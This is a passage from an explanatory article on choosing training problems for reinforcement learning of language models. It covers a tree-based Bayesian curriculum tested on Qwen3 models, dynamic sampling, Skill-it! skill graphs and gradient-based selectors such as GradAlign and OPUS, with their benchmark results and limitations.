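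Each problem has an estimated learning signal, based on how much its rewards vary over eight attempts, and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. A group's estimate is an average of its members' estimates that gives more weight to the more certain ones. Suppose a group has two problems with estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 and variances of 0.1 and 0.3. The first has a third of the variance, so it gets three times the weight, and the group's estimate is 0.7.

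To choose each problem for the next batch, the program starts at the top of the tree. It draws a random value for each branch from a range set by that branch's estimate and uncertainty, follows the branch with the highest value, and repeats this until it reaches a problem. A good result on one problem therefore makes the program more likely to visit neighbouring problems, but the estimate for each neighbour doesn't change until the model attempts it.

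McKenzie and colleagues tested the method, Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, on two Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Compared with random sampling, it increased the share of problems that contributed to training by roughly 40%, and the models learned the training problems faster. But they learned about equally fast with a version that had no tree and tracked each problem separately. Using the tree to share evidence between problems mainly changed which problems the models trained on, with more time spent on rare types.

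Results on other tests were mixed, and with the 8-billion-parameter model, no method scored highest on every benchmark. The tree-based curriculum did well on the science test GPQA-Diamond but worse than some alternatives on several mathematics tests. Random sampling scored higher on AIME 2025 than the methods that tracked problems separately, even though fewer of its problems contributed to training. In a separate experiment on medical questions, the tree-based method also scored lower than simpler methods on several tests.

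Another method, dynamic sampling, keeps generating attempts until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers. Every problem then contributes to training, but the larger model still did poorly on Chinese mathematics and on science, possibly because the program often skipped rare kinds of problem. A developer who picked problems only by their learning signal would have expected dynamic sampling to do best everywhere.

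The estimates themselves may be part of the difficulty. By the end of the main runs, 80% of the problems had reached the maximum uncertainty that the program allows. It makes sense for old results to become less reliable as the model changes, but estimates this uncertain are of little use for telling problems apart.

McKenzie and colleagues find that the tree's groups explain more of the variation in learning signal than random groups of the same sizes, although they explain only a modest amount in total. This also holds when the program doesn't use the tree to choose problems, so the similarities don't depend on the curriculum. They acknowledge that this supports only a correlation between neighbouring problems, and that the method also assumes that training on one problem affects nearby problems more than distant ones.

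A version that favors training problems near those in a chosen benchmark came closer to testing this assumption. Targeting AIME 2024 improved scores on AIME-style tests, while targeting a mixture of all the benchmarks helped more with Chinese mathematics. The share of problems that contributed to training stayed about the same, so the type of problem must matter as well as its difficulty. But the training set contained both English and Chinese problems, so some of the difference may come from direct practice on problems much like those in the test. The comparison doesn't establish how far the effects of training spread through the tree.

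The tree can't help with distant tasks. When McKenzie and colleagues added the science questions from GPQA-Diamond to the tree, all of them ended up in a branch with no training problems, so closeness in the tree couldn't show which mathematics problems would help with science. A developer who wants to know how mathematics training will affect coding may well have the same problem. Yet the curriculum that did well on GPQA-Diamond trained only on mathematics, so useful transfer can occur even where the tree can't predict it.

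### Measuring transfer before choosing data

An older method, *Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), does estimate how learning transfers. It builds a graph of skills in which an arrow from A to B means that training on A helps a model learn B. It infers the arrows from short training runs instead of correlations between answers.

For example, a developer could train one copy of a model on ratios and another on an even mixture of fractions and ratios, for the same number of steps. If the first copy ends with a loss of 1.2 on ratios and the second with 1.0, the developer draws an arrow from fractions to ratios, because the second copy did better with half as many ratio problems. The developer tests the reverse direction separately, by comparing the mixture with a copy trained only on fractions, so the graph can represent transfer in one direction but not the other.

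During the main training run, the method gives a skill more weight if it has strong arrows to skills on which the model's loss is still high. Suppose the arrow from fractions to ratios has strength 0.5 and the arrow from angles to ratios has strength 0.1. If the loss on ratios is 2, these arrows add 1 to the priority of fractions and 0.2 to the priority of angles. Both amounts shrink as the model gets better at ratios.

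This is close to what the student analogy was supposed to provide. The current losses serve as estimates of mastery, and the arrows show which training is likely to improve the weak skills. Mastery estimates alone would show that ratios are the weak skill, but not that training on fractions is a good way to improve it.

However, testing every pair of 50 skills to build the graph would take 1,225 runs on mixtures and another 50 on single skills. The arrows also come from one starting model and a short period of training, and they measure whether A helps a model that is also learning B, which can differ from direct transfer.

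More recent methods often use gradients instead of the separate runs. McKenzie and colleagues describe two from 2026. GradAlign, which Yang and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning, calculates the average gradient on a small set of trusted problems and prioritizes training problems whose gradients point the same way. OPUS, by Wang and colleagues, does something similar for pretraining and also accounts for the optimizer. Both estimate the effect of training on a chosen target, so they are closer to Skill-It than to CASS. They can also identify harmful data, because a gradient can point away from the target. But like other gradient forecasts, they predict the effect of only a short step of training.

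None of these methods selects problems based on what they would help a model learn later. McKenzie and colleagues suggest looking for "frontier expanders", problems that would make nearby hard problems learnable. Two problems might both have a 50% success rate, but one might help the model learn a whole group of problems it can't yet solve, while the other has only easy neighbours. The first would be the better choice, but their method currently gives both the same learning signal. Finding such problems would require recording how training on one part of the tree changes success rates in the others, which McKenzie and colleagues leave to future work.
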